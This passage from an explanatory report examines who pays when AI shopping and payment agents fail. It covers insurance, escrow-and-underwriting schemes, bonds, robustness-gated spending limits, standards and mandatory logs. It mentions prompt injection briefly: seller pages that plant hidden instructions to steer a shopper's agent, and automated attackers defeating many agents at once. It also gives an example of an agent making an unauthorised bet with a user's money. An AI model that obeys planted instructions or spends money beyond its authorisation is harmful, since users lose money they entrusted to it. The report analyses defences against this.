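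Trout and colleagues acknowledge this problem, pointing to signs that firms and their insurers have hidden the findings of cyber investigations so they can't be used as evidence of negligence. Insurers are more likely to improve safety when they can see and price precautions, when they share claims data, and when the law prevents them from hiding what went wrong. These conditions are still poor for agents, because insurers have few claims and tend to keep the data to themselves.

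The report's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance. The report's forecast that large firms could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 therefore warrants more caution than its account of why insurers might fail.

### One attack, a thousand claims

Three model providers account for more than 80% of the market for models that businesses build on, according to Trout and colleagues. This concentration makes it expensive to insure agents against weaknesses in the model.

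Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 25, so it needs about $25 million on hand. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, each shop has to pay $2,000 on top of its expected loss of $10,000. If one attack could defeat every shop's agent at once, the insurer needs $1 billion on hand, and each shop has to pay $80,000 on top of the same $10,000, a price few would accept.

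Insurers currently keep their coverage limits low and exclude failures of the underlying model. Deployers therefore bear the losses they can do least to prevent, and the model's provider still pays for none of them.

Such exclusions are also hard to apply. To find out whether the model or the shop's set-up caused a loss, an investigator may have to run the same conversation through the model without that set-up. This is impossible if the shop kept no record of the conversation.

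### A deposit and a promise to pay

A guarantee can cover a loss without anyone having to prove negligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars and loses it to an unauthorised bet. The article describes a proposal for such cases called the Agentic Risk Standard, set out by Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*. Their own example involves $10:

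1. The user and the agent's deployer sign an agreement that describes the task and sets a $2 fee. The fee goes into escrow, an account that neither side can draw on until someone has checked the result.
2. An underwriter, who works like an insurer, estimates the risk. It offers to cover the $10 for a premium of 20 cents if the deployer puts down a $1 deposit.
3. If both accept, the agent receives the $10 and makes the exchange.
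4. An evaluator compares the bank receipt with the agreement. If the exchange went as agreed, the deployer gets the fee and its deposit back.
5. If the agent lost the $10 in a way the policy covers, the user gets her $10 and her fee back. The deployer can lose its deposit, and the underwriter pays the other $9.

The user can still go ahead at her own risk if she refuses the premium or the deployer refuses the deposit. For simpler jobs, such as writing a report, the agent needs none of her money in advance, so the escrow is enough.

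When the $10 disappears, the deployer loses its $2 fee and its $1 deposit, or 30% of the user's loss. A firm with that share would spend about $1.2 million on protection in the $16 million example, while a platform that loses only a 2% commission would spend nothing. A more robust agent should also need a lower deposit and premium, which would help its deployer attract customers.

The scheme could give x402 stablecoin payments a form of refund. It works best when success is easy to check. A bank receipt shows whether someone exchanged $10, but the evaluator would find it harder to judge a user's complaint that a television is unsuitable for games.

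### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%, which they did not base on real agents. In the simulation, users bought cover when they expected to lose more than the premium, and deployers became less willing to accept a job as the deposit rose.

When the underwriter charged only its expected loss, users bought cover for 45% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%. The underwriter had a deficit of 1,412 in the simulation's units of money. Adding 10% to the premium gave it a surplus. When it doubled the premium, users bought cover for only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

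High uptake was a poor sign that an insurance scheme was financially sound. An underwriter that failed to recognise any risk sold cover for 82% of jobs because it charged almost nothing, and it ended with a deficit of 67,483.

Most of the 61% consists of losses that moved from users to underwriters and deployers, rather than harm that the scheme prevented, and the calculation doesn't subtract the premiums that users paid. Failures fell by 12% to 23% in these runs, because demands for a deposit led to some risky jobs being cancelled. The simulation shows that the scheme can compensate people, but it can't show whether deployers would build more robust agents, because each agent's failure rate stayed the same whatever its deployer stood to lose.

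### Bonds that cap the deployer's exposure

A bond is a large deposit that a deployer loses if its agent causes harm. It guarantees some money for victims even if the deployer has few other assets. It also shuts out small firms that cannot raise the money, including some with good agents.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose combining a bond with a limit on liability. People affected by an agent would vote, by contributing a special currency, on whether it may keep running. The deployer would post a bond, and its liability would be capped as long as the agent stayed within approved limits. Chandra and colleagues see the cap as a way to make outside control acceptable to deployers.

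A cap on liability can weaken the incentive that the bond creates. The platform in the earlier example has agents that face a 16% chance of a $100 million attack. If the law caps its liability at $25 million, even a rich platform will act like a firm with only $25 million and spend $1 million on protection instead of $3 million. The conditions for getting the cap would have to require the platform to spend the other $2 million on protection.

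A third-party guarantee, such as American Express's cover for agents' mistakes, will improve agents only if the guarantor charges platforms for their errors or removes platforms that make too many.

### Spending limits tied to tested robustness

A payment system could let robust agents spend more, instead of making firms pay for failures. Even a platform that bears none of the losses would then have a reason to invest in robustness, because a weak agent could spend less and would earn the platform less commission.

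*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes such a system. An agent takes three kinds of test, which measure whether it obeys constraints, resists invented facts and responds properly to ethical pressure. Its lowest result determines its spending limit, so strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. The scores fall over time, which reduces the limit, and random audits can reduce it sooner.

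Suppose a score of 0.5 allows an agent to risk $100, 0.7 allows $1,000 and 0.9 allows $10,000. An agent that scores 0.92, 0.81 and 0.75 gets the $1,000 limit because its lowest score is 0.75. If scores decay by 2% a month, that score drops below 0.7 after about three and a half months, and the limit falls to $100 unless the agent passes the tests again.

Baxi's argument that firms would invest in robustness depends on the market:

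- Customers must want agents at every spending level.
- Jobs at higher levels must pay more on average.
- The number of agents that qualify must not increase from one level to the next.

Suppose ten platforms qualify for purchases above $100 and split $2 million a year in commission equally. Each earns $200,000, which justifies spending $150,000 to pass the tests. If 20 platforms qualify, or if customers make only half as many large purchases, each platform earns $100,000 and the investment is no longer worthwhile. Baxi accepts that the incentive may fail in young or concentrated markets, and the market for shopping agents in 2026 is both young and concentrated.

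The formal proof also leaves out the cost of becoming robust. It assumes that all agents that qualify at each level split the work equally, so a more capable agent earns no more than a mediocre one. The proof therefore shows that qualifying brings in revenue, but not that the revenue exceeds the cost.

The three tests also need work. None of them specifically tests for prompt injection. Baxi reports that robustness was unrelated to a model's size, but one of the main comparisons included only nine models, too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship. The scheme also accepts only jobs whose results a machine can verify. The request "Find a good television for games" would have to become criteria such as a maximum price and a maximum screen delay.

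Baxi leaves open how to enforce the limits. The card networks seem well placed to do it, since they already register agents and issue payment tokens for them. But their limits would not stop an agent from paying in stablecoins.

### Minimum standards and mandatory logs

A minimum standard sets requirements for firms before anyone loses money, so it works even on those that could never pay for the harm. Courts and insurers can also use it as a shared measure of reasonable care. Trout and colleagues compare AI standards with those of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers helped to found in 1894 because electrical equipment was causing fires. Builders, shops and eventually lawmakers came to rely on its tests.

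ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires firms to test reliability but does not set a minimum score. AIUC-1, a standard for agents that the lead author's company maintains, requires agents to reach set scores in quarterly tests. For robustness, a required score is more useful than a rule that an agent must have "safeguards", because some filters stop far fewer attacks than others. But the score also depends on the attacker. After more training, Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded six times as often against the same Anthropic model, so a standard that keeps using last year's attacks will soon certify weak agents.

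The "rule of two" allows an agent, whatever its score, to do at most two of the following: read material from strangers, see private data, and send messages or make important changes. A shopping agent that reads listings, can see the user's address and pays without approval breaks this rule. The platform could comply by asking the user to approve each purchase, but this would make the agent less useful.

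A low standard can do harm. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule that applies only to deployers lets the provider do less. Trout and colleagues warn against protecting every certified firm from lawsuits, which would remove firms' reason to do more than the certificate requires.

Mandatory logs would more directly raise the share of losses that platforms bear. If victims can trace half of their losses to a platform instead of a quarter, the platform's best spending in the $16 million example rises from $1 million to $1.8 million, and the remaining loss falls from $8 million to $5.7 million. Logs would also help honest shops answer false claims and help insurers find out what caused a loss. But they cost money to store, and thieves may target them because they record in detail what people buy.

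Firms may not keep good logs voluntarily. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, argues that unclear law deters monitoring. If a platform's lawyers cannot tell whether a court will treat records of its agent's failures as proof of care or as proof that the platform knew about the problem, they may advise it to record less. A clear duty to keep logs would remove that choice, and a rule that gives firms credit for finding and fixing faults would reduce the legal risk of keeping them.

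Lawmakers could also act against sellers who mislead agents. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act mainly concerns manipulative online design, such as pages that push people into purchases or subscriptions. If the Act also covered pages that steer a shopper's agent, it would shift some of the loss to sellers, who can avoid it simply by leaving out the hidden instruction. The Act would have little effect on a criminal who closes the shop after a week, so platforms would still need agents that can resist the instruction.
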